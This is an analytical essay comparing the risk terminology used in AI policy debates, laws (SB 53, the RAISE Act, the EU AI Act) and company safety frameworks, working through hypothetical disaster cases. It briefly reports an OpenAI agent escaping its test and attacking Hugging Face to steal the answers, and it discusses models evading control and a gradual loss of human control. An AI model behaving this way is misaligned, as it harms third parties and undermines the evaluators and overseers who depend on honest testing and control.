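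Jecker (2024) made a similar complaint in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, blaming the "headline-grabbing nature" of existential risk for diverting attention. Experiments have found little sign that warnings about existential risk make readers care less about present harms, but readers' opinions don't show how parliaments spend their time. The summits offer some evidence about governments. RUSI argues that Bletchley's narrow focus complemented work on a much wider set of issues at the United Nations, the OECD and the G20. In Paris in 2025, speakers dismissed existential risk but still said little about present harms.

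In a position paper, AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, raises a different objection to talk of humanity's survival. It argues that such talk can seem neutral, because almost nobody wants humanity to end, and that this lets people avoid democratic questions on which they disagree. Critch had recommended "extinction" for nearly the same reason, because he thought it would let people discuss the danger and start cooperating without first settling a political dispute. Both can be right, because people who agree to prevent extinction may still disagree about who should own AI or whose jobs it should replace.

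People can discuss the future of AI without discussing extinction. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* answers the charge of distraction by arguing that people should consider only the futures they can understand reasonably well from what they now know about AI and society. The essay then asks whether truly transformative AI falls within that limit, the question on which the two sides disagree.

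### Fear as a sales pitch

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) accuses AI companies of talking about existential risk for strategic reasons. Kayser-Bril, AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, starts with a December 1953 meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York of executives from several American cigarette companies, who feared that the government might act on new scientific findings about smoking. They decided to ask for more research instead of attacking the findings directly, and other industries later copied them. He argues that AI companies have done something new by announcing that their own products could wipe out civilisation, whereas even the nuclear power industry always played down the risk of catastrophe.

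Kayser-Bril argues that the companies wanted to escape regulation. In early 2023 the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and other documented problems. That March, Elon Musk and some other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. Kayser-Bril thinks such warnings made the current problems look small and suggested that only the makers of AI could control it. He adds that Musk did something similar in 2013 by promoting the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to thwart plans for a high-speed railway in California.

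His best evidence comes from Brussels. A European Commission document from 2021 didn't list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement in a speech, and seconds later praised voluntary rules that the companies had designed in the United States. A few months after that, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

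These events fit his theory, but they don't show that the warning caused the retreat. The French and German governments were also asking for lighter rules, partly to protect their own AI start-ups. Even if the companies were trying to divert lawmakers, some lawmakers still wrote new rules for them. The Act that the Union adopted in 2024 contains duties for the most capable general-purpose models that were not in the Commission's original proposal.

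Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed the power of the "existential risk" story and used it than that there was a conspiracy. He also thinks politicians and journalists probably found the story easier to relate to than statistical bias.

Other critics describe the warnings as advertising. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, argue that anyone who says a technology can destroy civilisation is also vouching for its power, and so for its market value. They start from a sociological account of "moral panics", in which the press and politicians exaggerate a minor incident and blame a marginal group. With AI, they say, the alarm comes from the people selling the product, who also ask for huge investments, subsidised energy and looser environmental rules. Luccioni and LaCroix think protesters can unintentionally help the companies by attacking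 "AI" as a single thing with a will of its own, because the companies want people to see it that way.

Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, compares the warnings to an old sales technique. In the 1970s Gene Amdahl, a former IBM engineer, complained that IBM's salespeople spread "fear, uncertainty and doubt" among customers who were thinking of buying his machines. Kherroubi Garcia argues that AI companies now do this with their own products. OpenAI withheld its GPT-2 model in 2019 because of "concerns about malicious applications". In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, and formed a consortium to prepare the cybersecurity industry for it. Kherroubi Garcia thinks each company does this to present itself as the only one fit to design such systems safely, and even to regulate them.

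GPT-2 is a good example for him, since OpenAI released the full model nine months later and no disaster followed. But a precaution can be sincere even if it turns out to be unnecessary. Mythos is a much worse example. Three months after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's agent escaped its test. *Frontier Panic* (Wakefield, 2026) recounts how it attacked the hosting platform Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. After that, a warning about AI and cyberattacks was hard to dismiss as a sales pitch.

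A bigger problem with the accusation about motive is that the companies didn't start the warnings. Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence as an existential risk in 2002, thirteen years before OpenAI existed. Kayser-Bril and Kherroubi Garcia both treat the March 2023 appeal for a pause as part of the industry's strategy, but the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, organised it. Luccioni and LaCroix call company heads, chief scientists and investors "the primary proponents" of catastrophic risk narratives. That overlooks Bengio, a university professor; Soares, whose institute wants the companies to stop; and the British campaigners who want Parliament to ban superintelligence, which several of these companies are trying to build.

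Kayser-Bril's comparison with nuclear power can also support the opposite conclusion. If no other industry has found it profitable to say that its product might kill everyone, perhaps some AI executives say so because they believe it.

UKTN's *The AI Safety Summit was a success* (2023) asks readers to take people such as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Geoffrey Hinton at their word. That seems reasonable for Hinton, who had left Google that spring and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers, but Altman deserves less trust because he had a product to sell and rules to negotiate.

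Companies can benefit from warnings of extinction even if everyone who gives them is sincere. According to an article in Scientific American, AI executives met President Biden in the summer of 2023 and made "toothless voluntary commitments", while hinting at apocalyptic threats instead of real ones. Independent scientists have made the fear of extinction respectable, and a company can use that fear to win credit for promises that require little of it.

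### The frontier as permission

"Frontier" sounds less alarming than "existential", but some critics want to get rid of it too. Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, published in *AI and Ethics*, calls on people to reject "so-called 'frontier AI'" and presents the term as harmful in itself. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* cites her criticism but uses the term throughout, defining it much as the Bletchley Declaration does. It also lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that have adopted the term.

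Sanders and Schneier (2024), in *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*, object to the frontier metaphor because of what Americans did on the original frontier. In 1893 the historian Frederick Jackson Turner argued that the westward movement of settlers was the key to American history and had produced self-reliant individuals. In the 1980s historians such as Patricia Nelson Limerick began to describe the victims of that movement. Sanders and Schneier draw on these historians to argue that the frontier gave powerful people a convenient excuse to take what they wanted, a "permission structure for imperialism and exploitation". They fear that people will use AI in the same way.

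Sanders and Schneier's closest parallel is the California gold rush, when miners trespassed on public land and the authorities let them stake private claims to the minerals and exploit the water. They think AI companies treated data the same way, training models on copyrighted work before anyone had tested whether the law allowed it. OpenAI paid dozens of Kenyans little more than a dollar an hour to process data, some of which contained graphic descriptions of murder and child abuse. Developers of self-driving vehicles tried to skip permits and faked demonstrations of what their vehicles could do.

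The two authors also worry about "American exceptionalism", the belief that the United States need not follow the rules that apply to other countries. Applied to AI, it could justify an arms race with China and weapons that Americans would consider intolerable in an enemy's hands. It could also discourage regulation elsewhere, since Europeans may see little reason to restrain their own companies while American ones do as they like.

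These are serious abuses, but the essay doesn't show that the word "frontier" led to any of them. A company that needs training data and can get it for nothing already has a strong reason to take it. Sanders and Schneier mention that Uber and Airbnb got around local laws on taxis and hotels, but those companies did so without using the term "frontier AI". At most, the metaphor makes such behaviour look adventurous. Sanders and Schneier's proposed remedies don't depend on the word either: decent conditions for data workers, stricter standards on bias, publicly run AI models, and limits on corporate profits or a basic income to share the gains.

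Wakefield, a geographer who admires the old frontier, has almost the opposite complaint. She argues that "frontier" once suggested an open edge where people could experiment, and that discussion of AI safety has turned it into a barrier. The public, she says, now sees the frontier model as something like an atomic bomb, "governable only through the specialized expertise of AI labs and safety organizations". She would prefer teenagers and hobbyists to be free to modify powerful models.

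Sanders and Schneier fear that the word "frontier" encourages companies to ignore rules, while Wakefield fears that it encourages everyone else to accept the companies' rules. Part of the disagreement comes from the two meanings of "frontier AI". The term may suggest freedom when it means unexplored territory, but it suggests control when it means models that could endanger the public. Neither essay shows which association influences lawmakers more.

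### Who coined "frontier AI"?

On 16 October 2023 the British government announced that the Bletchley summit would seek agreement on the risks of "Frontier AI". Jack Stilgoe, who was due to take part, complained that the government had "let the AI industry set the agenda". He said that OpenAI had coined the term and that the risks under discussion were "mostly imaginary".

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, asked him for a source. According to Making Science Public, Ó hÉigeartaigh said the first proper definition of the phrase he could find was in the July 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, which had "a few OpenAI coauthors, but predominantly others". He added that he understood the phrase was in use earlier.

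The published record supports him on both points, but it doesn't show who first used the phrase in its dangerous sense in conversation, or who suggested it for the paper. Counting authors also doesn't measure influence, since a few people from a leading company may have influence out of proportion to their number.

Even if Stilgoe is wrong about who coined the term, he may be right about who set the agenda. The UK government said in its introduction to the summit that it would choose which AI systems to discuss "based on the risks they may pose". It planned to invite a small number of countries, companies, academics and civil society representatives "who have already done thinking in this area". This favoured people who already worked on the dangers of frontier models, many of whom were employed by the companies that built those models. Stilgoe and others planned a separate event on 31 October,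 the day before the summit, about subjects such as policing, workers' rights, privacy and AI's effect on the climate.

After the summit, AlgoSoc (2023) published an opinion piece calling the "frontier model" agenda an effort at "safety washing". In an essay on the European University Institute's website, Shannon Vallor and others ask who defines the agenda of "frontier AI" and who controls the means of producing it. They argue that these questions go deeper than testing models before release, which took up much of the discussion at Bletchley. A model could pass every safety test and still give a few companies enormous power.

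As for "mostly imaginary", that was easier to say in 2023 than after the attack on Hugging Face.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The companies quickly adopted the word "frontier" for themselves. On 26 July 2023, twenty days after Anderljung and colleagues published their paper, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum. They said it would promote the safe and responsible development of frontier models, which they defined as large models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models".

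This definition is more flattering to the companies than the one in the paper, because Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models partly by the danger they could pose, while the companies defined them only by how far ahead they were. The companies did mention possible risks to individuals and society when they explained the forum's purpose. But read literally, their definition excluded every model then in existence, including the ones they were selling. Critics who think "frontier" directs attention towards the future could cite it as a strong example.

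Wakefield quotes the details of the forum's later twelve-month rule, which allow models to be compared on either ordinary performance tests or "high-risk capability assessments". A model can therefore qualify as ahead of its rivals because it is unusually good at something dangerous.

Four leading companies liked the label "frontier" enough to use it in the name of their joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. This doesn't show that they created the term or controlled how others used it, and the British government adopted the researchers' definition instead of the companies'.

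### "Regulatory capture" and the companies' rules

People on the American right also suspect the companies of exploiting fear. David Sacks, a technology investor who served as President Trump's "AI czar", accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which means influencing regulation so much that it serves the industry. Fortune (2026) reported in August that he had repeated the charge on his podcast. He believes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses fear of AI to get the government to adopt rules that suit the company. In September Sacks told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic".

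Sacks and Kayser-Bril both suspect that AI companies talk about catastrophe out of self-interest, but Kayser-Bril thinks the companies want to avoid regulation and Sacks thinks they want to obtain it. Both could be partly right if companies want to replace strict rules with ones they can easily follow. But nobody can test the accusation if a strict law, a weak law and no law at all can each count as evidence that the companies planned the outcome. To test it, a critic would need to say beforehand which rules would hurt the companies, and then check whether the companies opposed them.

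The critics also want different things. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that Sacks thinks companies that want to slow down should do so without asking for anything in return. He wants product liability to discipline them by making them pay for the damage their products cause, and he opposes requiring government approval for models. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, published in the left-leaning *New Republic*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but also doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

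Regulatory capture could happen even if everyone were honest about the danger, because rules written in good faith could still protect the largest companies from competition. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process. Start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

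Whether these terms serve AI companies depends on whom the rules cover. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, explains that California's SB 53 applies its strictest requirements only to frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. New York amended its law in March 2026 to use California's language. In these laws, "frontier" is still somewhat flattering, but it also identifies the companies that must do the most paperwork. A start-up with little revenue escapes the strictest duties even if its model is very capable. This weakens the charge of regulatory capture against such laws, though not against a certification system that applied to everyone.

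Maldonado also answers the complaint that frontier laws neglect present harms. She points out that legislators didn't design them to protect privacy or civil rights, which other laws cover. Colorado and California have rules on automated decisions, and Illinois has amended its Human Rights Act. These laws apply to how people use a system, whatever the size of the model behind it. A biased hiring program may run on a cheap model that no definition of "frontier" would include, so a frontier law that covered discrimination would miss many of the systems that discriminate.

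These laws show that states can regulate frontier models and everyday uses of AI at the same time. But officials may not enforce them well, and legislators might have made them stronger if they had spent less time on catastrophes.

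## What each term commits its users to

Anyone who uses one of these terms takes a position, often without noticing, on which outcomes count, how large they must be, whether they must be permanent, what evidence could show that the risk is present, and what people should do about it. Research papers use "catastrophic" for disasters of very different sizes. California law applies the word to disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Some companies subject to this law use "catastrophic" or "severe" in their safety policies for much larger disasters.

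### Numbers in the laws

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an online copy of the law, contains the full definition. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to harm of that size in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- provide expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
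- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

SB 53's definition of a catastrophe excludes many deadly events. If a frontier model gave thousands of patients fatally wrong medical advice, that would not qualify, because bad advice isn't one of the causes the law lists and the deaths would not come from a single incident. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from information that people could have found elsewhere in much the same form.

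The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition, but adds that a fall in share value doesn't count as property damage. The governor signed the amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has passed a law that takes effect the same day, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes that law's definition of catastrophic risk as "virtually identical" to the other two.

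The European Union's term, "systemic risk", does not require a minimum number of deaths. The AI Act applies it to risks that come from the most capable general-purpose models and could spread widely and seriously affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. The code concentrates on four dangers, which Maldonado lists as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Only the first necessarily involves something designed to kill people.

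### Words in the company policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for the "most severe potential harms from advanced AI", such as existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". In a footnote, the company says it uses the phrase in its plain meaning and deals with legal definitions, such as California's, in separate documents. The first version of the policy, in 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as an example. Anthropic therefore now uses "catastrophic risk" in both a legal sense, which can apply to as few as 51 injured people, and a plain sense, which extends to the end of humanity.

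OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. When OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), to meet its legal duties, it described the older framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer document's definition of "systemic risk" includes "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm". "Systemic risk" is a European term, "foreseeable and material" is Californian wording, and "severe harm" is OpenAI's own phrase.

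Google DeepMind also prefers "severe". Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework and described the framework's purpose as identifying and reducing "severe risks from advanced AI models". The framework sets out abilities that could lead to severe harm if the company added no safeguards, and testers check whether a model is close to having them.

"Severe" is hard to apply without a number. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria, many taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether a company had stated the greatest risk it would accept, in terms of how likely and how bad a harm would be. Every company scored below 25 per cent on that criterion. Stelling and colleagues blamed the use of words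 such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. They also pointed out that when a company states its limit, outsiders can see if it later relaxes that limit.

OpenAI's figures don't entirely solve this problem, because they define how bad a harm must be but not how likely it must be before the company refuses to release a model. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but someone still has to decide what is sufficient.

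### Five points of comparison

The table compares these texts with the main research definitions.

| Text and term | Outcomes and minimum size | Must the harm be permanent? | Evidence that the risk is present | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident of a listed kind | no | the developer's assessment, using its own thresholds | publish and follow a safety framework, and report incidents |
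| New York's RAISE Act, "catastrophic risk" (from January 2027) | the same | no | the same | much the same |
| EU AI Act and code of practice, "systemic risk" | large-scale effects on health, safety, rights or society, with no death toll | no | the model's capabilities and reach | assess and reduce the risk |
| Anthropic, "catastrophic risk" | the most severe harms, with no figure | no | capability thresholds | stronger safeguards at each threshold |
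| OpenAI, "severe harm" | thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | no | tests in three areas of capability | safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Google DeepMind, "severe risks" | severe harm, judged through capabilities | no | capability tests | safeguards when a model reaches a set level |
| Shevlane and colleagues, "extreme risk" | tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars, or grave political disruption | no | tests of a model's abilities and aims | caution in training and releasing the model |
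| Hendrycks and colleagues, "catastrophic risk" | devastation for vast numbers of people | no | arguments about misuse, competition, accidents and loss of control | regulation, agreements between countries and safety research |
| Bostrom and Ćirković, "global catastrophic risk" | roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage | no | past disasters and scientific models | prevention and preparation |
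| Bostrom, Ord and Greaves, "existential risk" | extinction, or the loss of most of humanity's potential or expected value | yes | indirect evidence, and a judgement about which futures are good | prevention before the first such event |
| Critch, "extinction" | the death of all humans | yes | indirect evidence | prevention before the first such event |

As the third column shows, only "existential" and "extinction" require the harm to be permanent, though the other terms can include permanent harm. Permanence also affects the evidence available, because officials have records of past attacks to count but no human extinction has ever happened.

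The usual way round this is to test a model's abilities, but that becomes harder as models improve. Anthropic (2026) said in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. A precise threshold for harm is of limited use if testers can't tell whether a model has the abilities to cause that harm.

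### An attack on a power grid

Three hypothetical cases show how much the choice of term matters. In the first, criminals use AI to attack a power grid in winter. The lights and heating fail across a region, 200 people die, and the damage costs $5 billion.

This attack causes four times the deaths that the definition in California's SB 53 requires, and perhaps five times the damage, but the law counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. If the criminals give a model the target and leave it alone for a week, the attack counts. If they supervise the model throughout and approve each step, it probably does not, unless the model also escapes their control. For biological weapons, expert-level help from the model is enough.

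The $5 billion might not qualify the blackout under the law either, since the law counts damage to property and much of a blackout's cost is lost business. This would matter if nobody had died, but it doesn't here because of the 200 deaths.

The European code covers the attack more easily, since its list includes cyberattacks and it sets no minimum number of deaths. OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't cover it, because 200 deaths and $5 billion are far too small. OpenAI could still act, because cybersecurity is one of the three areas in which it tests models. A model that could bring down one regional grid might well be able to do much worse, and OpenAI's safeguards depend on what the model can do.

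Anthropic's definition probably doesn't cover the attack, which would not destabilise the world. None of the four capability thresholds in its policy is about help with cyberattacks, although the company addresses other dangers through its rules for users. It is a matter of judgement whether Google DeepMind would call the attack severe. The attack is too small to be an extreme risk as Shevlane and colleagues defined it, and far too small to be a global catastrophe.

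A disaster can be "catastrophic" under Californian law yet far too small to be "severe" under the policy of a company that must obey that law, even though "catastrophic" is at least as strong as "severe" in ordinary English.

### A pandemic that society survives

In the second case, terrorists use AI to design a virus. It kills 20 million people, about as many as the First World War, but governments, schools and trade recover within fifteen years.

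Nearly every definition covers this case. Under SB 53, the model must have provided expert-level help, and the information must not have been available elsewhere in a similar form. A developer might argue that its model only collected published papers, but the case would clearly meet the test if the model solved a problem the terrorists could not. OpenAI's thresholds are thousands of times lower than the death toll. Anthropic's policy refers to new weapons that could do at least as much harm as Covid-19. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused almost 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, so this virus would qualify.

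The pandemic is also a global catastrophe by the 2008 threshold of roughly 10 million deaths. It would have to kill about forty times as many people to meet the stricter threshold that some researchers use, the death of a tenth of humanity.

The attack is not an existential catastrophe, because society recovers. But it may still have created an existential risk, because nobody could have known when the terrorists released the virus that it would stop at 20 million. If there was a 1 per cent chance of a collapse with no recovery, the risk was existential even though the catastrophe that followed wasn't. This is one reason why people who disagree about the words can often agree on precautions against biological weapons.

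### Losing control over decades

In the third case, companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI systems over forty years, because competitors that do so are faster and cheaper. There are no attackers or mass deaths, but most people end up with no work that anyone needs and no way to bargain for a larger share of what the machines produce. People still vote, though the politicians they elect can no longer change much.

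SB 53 doesn't cover this. There is no single incident, nobody has died, and the systems haven't evaded anyone's control, because people gave them control. Even a more violent version might not count. If a hundred separate AI incidents over ten years killed 40 people each, 4,000 people would die, but none of the incidents would reach the threshold for deaths.

OpenAI's framework is also a poor fit for a slow loss of political power. As The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains, a capability counts only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. A slow loss of political power might be irreversible, but it is very hard to measure and causes few of the deaths or losses in the definition of severe harm. Manipulation is one of the ways people might lose political control, but Goldman and Kahn (2025),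 in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Five months later Google DeepMind, which also uses the word "severe", moved in the opposite direction and added harmful manipulation to its own framework.

The European code also covers manipulation and loss of control, but the invented case could happen without anyone being manipulated and with every machine still obeying its owner. The AI Act's phrase about effects on society as a whole is broad enough to include the case, though a regulator would struggle to attribute it to any particular model. Anthropic's definition might also include it, as a fundamental change to global systems, but its thresholds mostly concern weapons, sabotage and very rapid technical progress.

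"Extreme risk" is a better fit because Shevlane and colleagues included the disempowerment of publics and governments in the term, although their tests would probably miss it.

The case is existential in Bostrom's sense if people can never take back control and the future is much worse as a result, but not if they can take it back after a century. Neither outcome is extinction, because everyone is still alive.

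In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" existential risk. In a decisive risk, an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The usual example is a superintelligence that seizes power. In an accumulative risk, smaller harms weaken society over time, until a shock that it could once have survived causes a collapse with no recovery.

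Kasirzadeh describes how this could happen in a scenario set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals turn household devices into networks that attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design deadlier germs. Governments watch everyone, and people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to deal with. For example, a government that people no longer trust will struggle more to organise them in a blackout or an epidemic. Eventually one more shock spreads from system to system, and they all fail together.

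The scenario shows that such a collapse is conceivable, but not how likely it is. Societies also repair themselves, and Kasirzadeh's diagram of the process includes partial recoveries before the collapse. The idea doesn't make every social harm an existential risk, because Kasirzadeh defines both kinds of existential risk by an outcome from which humanity can't recover. The two kinds differ in how humanity reaches that outcome.

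The distinction matters for definitions that depend on a single event. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord, who used "catastrophe" for "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". By that definition, the invented case could destroy humanity's potential without being an existential catastrophe, because it does not happen at any one moment. SB 53 is also limited to single events, but for a more practical reason, because regulators can investigate an incident much more easily than a trend.

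But the case doesn't quite match Kasirzadeh's accumulative kind either. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis ends with a triggering event and a collapse, whereas here factories keep running and shops stay full, but people never get their power back. Bostrom's definition can cover this because it requires a permanent loss but no final shock. Using "accumulative existential risk" for a stable world that people no longer control would require dropping the trigger from the definition.

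| Definition | Power-grid attack: 200 deaths | Pandemic: 20 million deaths, then recovery | Gradual loss of control, no mass deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | only if the model acted without human oversight or evaded control | yes, if it provided expert-level help | no |
| EU AI Act and code | yes | yes | partly |
| Anthropic | probably not | yes | arguably |
| OpenAI | no | yes | no |
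| Google DeepMind | unclear | yes | only where manipulation is involved |
| Extreme risk (Shevlane and colleagues) | no | yes | yes |
| Catastrophic risk (Hendrycks and colleagues) | probably not | yes | yes, if it amounts to a permanent dystopia |
| Global catastrophic risk (2008) | no | yes | no, if judged by deaths |
| Existential risk (Bostrom) | no | no | yes, if permanent and bad enough |
| Extinction | no | no | no |

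### Whether a low threshold already covers extinction

A law that applies to disasters that kill more than 50 people seems to apply to one that kills everybody. Its supporters could then say that laws don't need the word "extinction", since the milder word "catastrophic" already includes it and more people will accept it.

A legal definition of catastrophic risk based on a minimum number of deaths mostly covers extinction too. A foreseeable chance that a frontier model will escape its developer's control and kill everyone is a catastrophic risk under SB 53, even though the law never mentions extinction. An extinction that came about through many small steps might not be covered, because it might involve no single incident. Existential risks other than extinction may also fall outside the definition. A permanent dictatorship might kill fewer than 50 people in any one incident, in which case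 SB 53's death threshold would not cover it, and a lower threshold might not either.

The argument is much weaker when applied to precautions. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, to describe their risk assessments when they release a model, and to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. These duties are the same whether the worst plausible outcome is 60 deaths or 8 billion, and the law sets no maximum acceptable level of risk.

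The law permits stricter precautions for graver risks but does not require them. Its opening findings refer to care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but they describe the legislature's intentions, not developers' duties. Developers may use several tiers of thresholds in their frameworks, but this is optional. A company can therefore comply without a separate plan for extinction. The law allows fines of up to $1 million for breaking its rules, with no higher limit for the gravest risks. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains unclear what would count as a violation of a company's own framework.

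One standard of acceptable risk can't suit both extinction and much smaller disasters. Suppose a regulator accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an incident that kills 50 people, which is 0.005 expected deaths a year. For extinction to cause equally few expected deaths, its chance would have to be about 1 in 1.6 trillion. No test of an AI model could show that the chance was that low, and hardly anyone would insist on it. But if the regulator accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year because that chance was acceptable for the smaller incident, it would be accepting 800,000 expected deaths a year.

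An extinction would leave no one to learn from it. Stelling and colleagues observe that older dangerous industries gradually improved their safety practices by learning from accidents, and SB 53's incident reports depend on the same kind of learning.

There is a good defence of the low threshold against part of this criticism. For biological weapons, the right precautions hardly depend on the final number of deaths, because the same safeguard might stop a virus that would kill 60 people and one that would kill 60 million. Small incidents could also give warning of larger ones. If a model evades control and causes a billion dollars of damage, people will learn something important before a more capable model does the same. But this argument about warnings holds only if disasters grow gradually, and not if people can't recover from the first serious loss of control.

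Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers that call for different levels of precaution, so the term alone doesn't determine how strict precautions should be. The July 2026 version recommends that developers across the industry guard against opportunistic theft if their models could help people with basic technical training make known weapons. If models could help a well-funded team invent new weapons, it recommends security strong enough to resist much more capable attackers. Once AI can automate the research of large, first-rate teams, it recommends that developers be able to show that even their own chief executives could not misuse the models to cause a catastrophe.

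The term "catastrophic risk" doesn't determine whether a company will stop, either. It appears in both the first version of Anthropic's policy and the February 2026 version, but the promise attached to it has changed a great deal. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic first committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In February 2026 the company separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and explained that it could not follow the industry-wide recommendations by itself. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it still commits to delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that the risk is contained.

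### How laws define a "frontier model"

SB 53 covers catastrophic risks only from frontier models. If the criminals in the first case use a model that is too small to be "frontier", the same 200 deaths fall outside the definition. The lawmakers acknowledge in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models that are behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risks, and that California may then need another law.

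A definition of "frontier model" can use the computing power that went into a model, what the model can do, or how much money its developer spent. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, compares several definitions. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, had two. One described models that performed well at dangerous tasks, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The other, a stopgap that officials could apply at once, covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

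The vetoed Californian bill, SB 1047, shows how much a definition can depend on "or" and "and". The May 2024 version covered models that had used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations *or* could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The final version covered models that had used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train. If a developer in 2028 matched the 2024 model with half the computing, the May version would have covered the new model but the final version would not. If the price of computing fell so far that 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost $60 million, the final version would also have excluded a model trained with that many operations, even if the computing threshold had stayed the same.

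Under European Union law, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has them if it used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the American figure. According to Maldonado, a developer can challenge the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also designate a model that used less computing, based on factors such as its test results and number of users.

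SB 53 returned to the simpler test of whether training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including any later training by the developer. It uses revenue only to decide which developers have the strictest duties. New York's law originally had a $100 million cost test and covered models trained to imitate larger ones, but the 2026 amendments removed both provisions. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two states require identical safety frameworks.

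Computing power can be predicted before training, and outsiders can check it more easily than a model's understanding of virology. But *Legal Considerations* points out that computing power is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so the definition can go wrong at either step. A model might become very capable with little computing power, or it might use a great deal and be harmless because its abilities have nothing to do with weapons, hacking or escaping control.

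If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a dangerous model that took 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train in 2023 would take only 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2026. That is a quarter of California's threshold, so the law would no longer apply to an equally dangerous model. Developers may also change their behaviour to avoid the threshold, for example by stopping a training run just below it. Maldonado describes another way to stay below it, which is to train a small model on a large one's answers and so pass on many of its abilities with little computing. Some newer models also do much of their computing when they answer a question, which a threshold based on training doesn't count.

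The category can become too wide at the same time. No model on the market had passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations when Biden signed his order. Maldonado reports that Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025, and that the research group Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those models will no longer be near the frontier in the ordinary sense.

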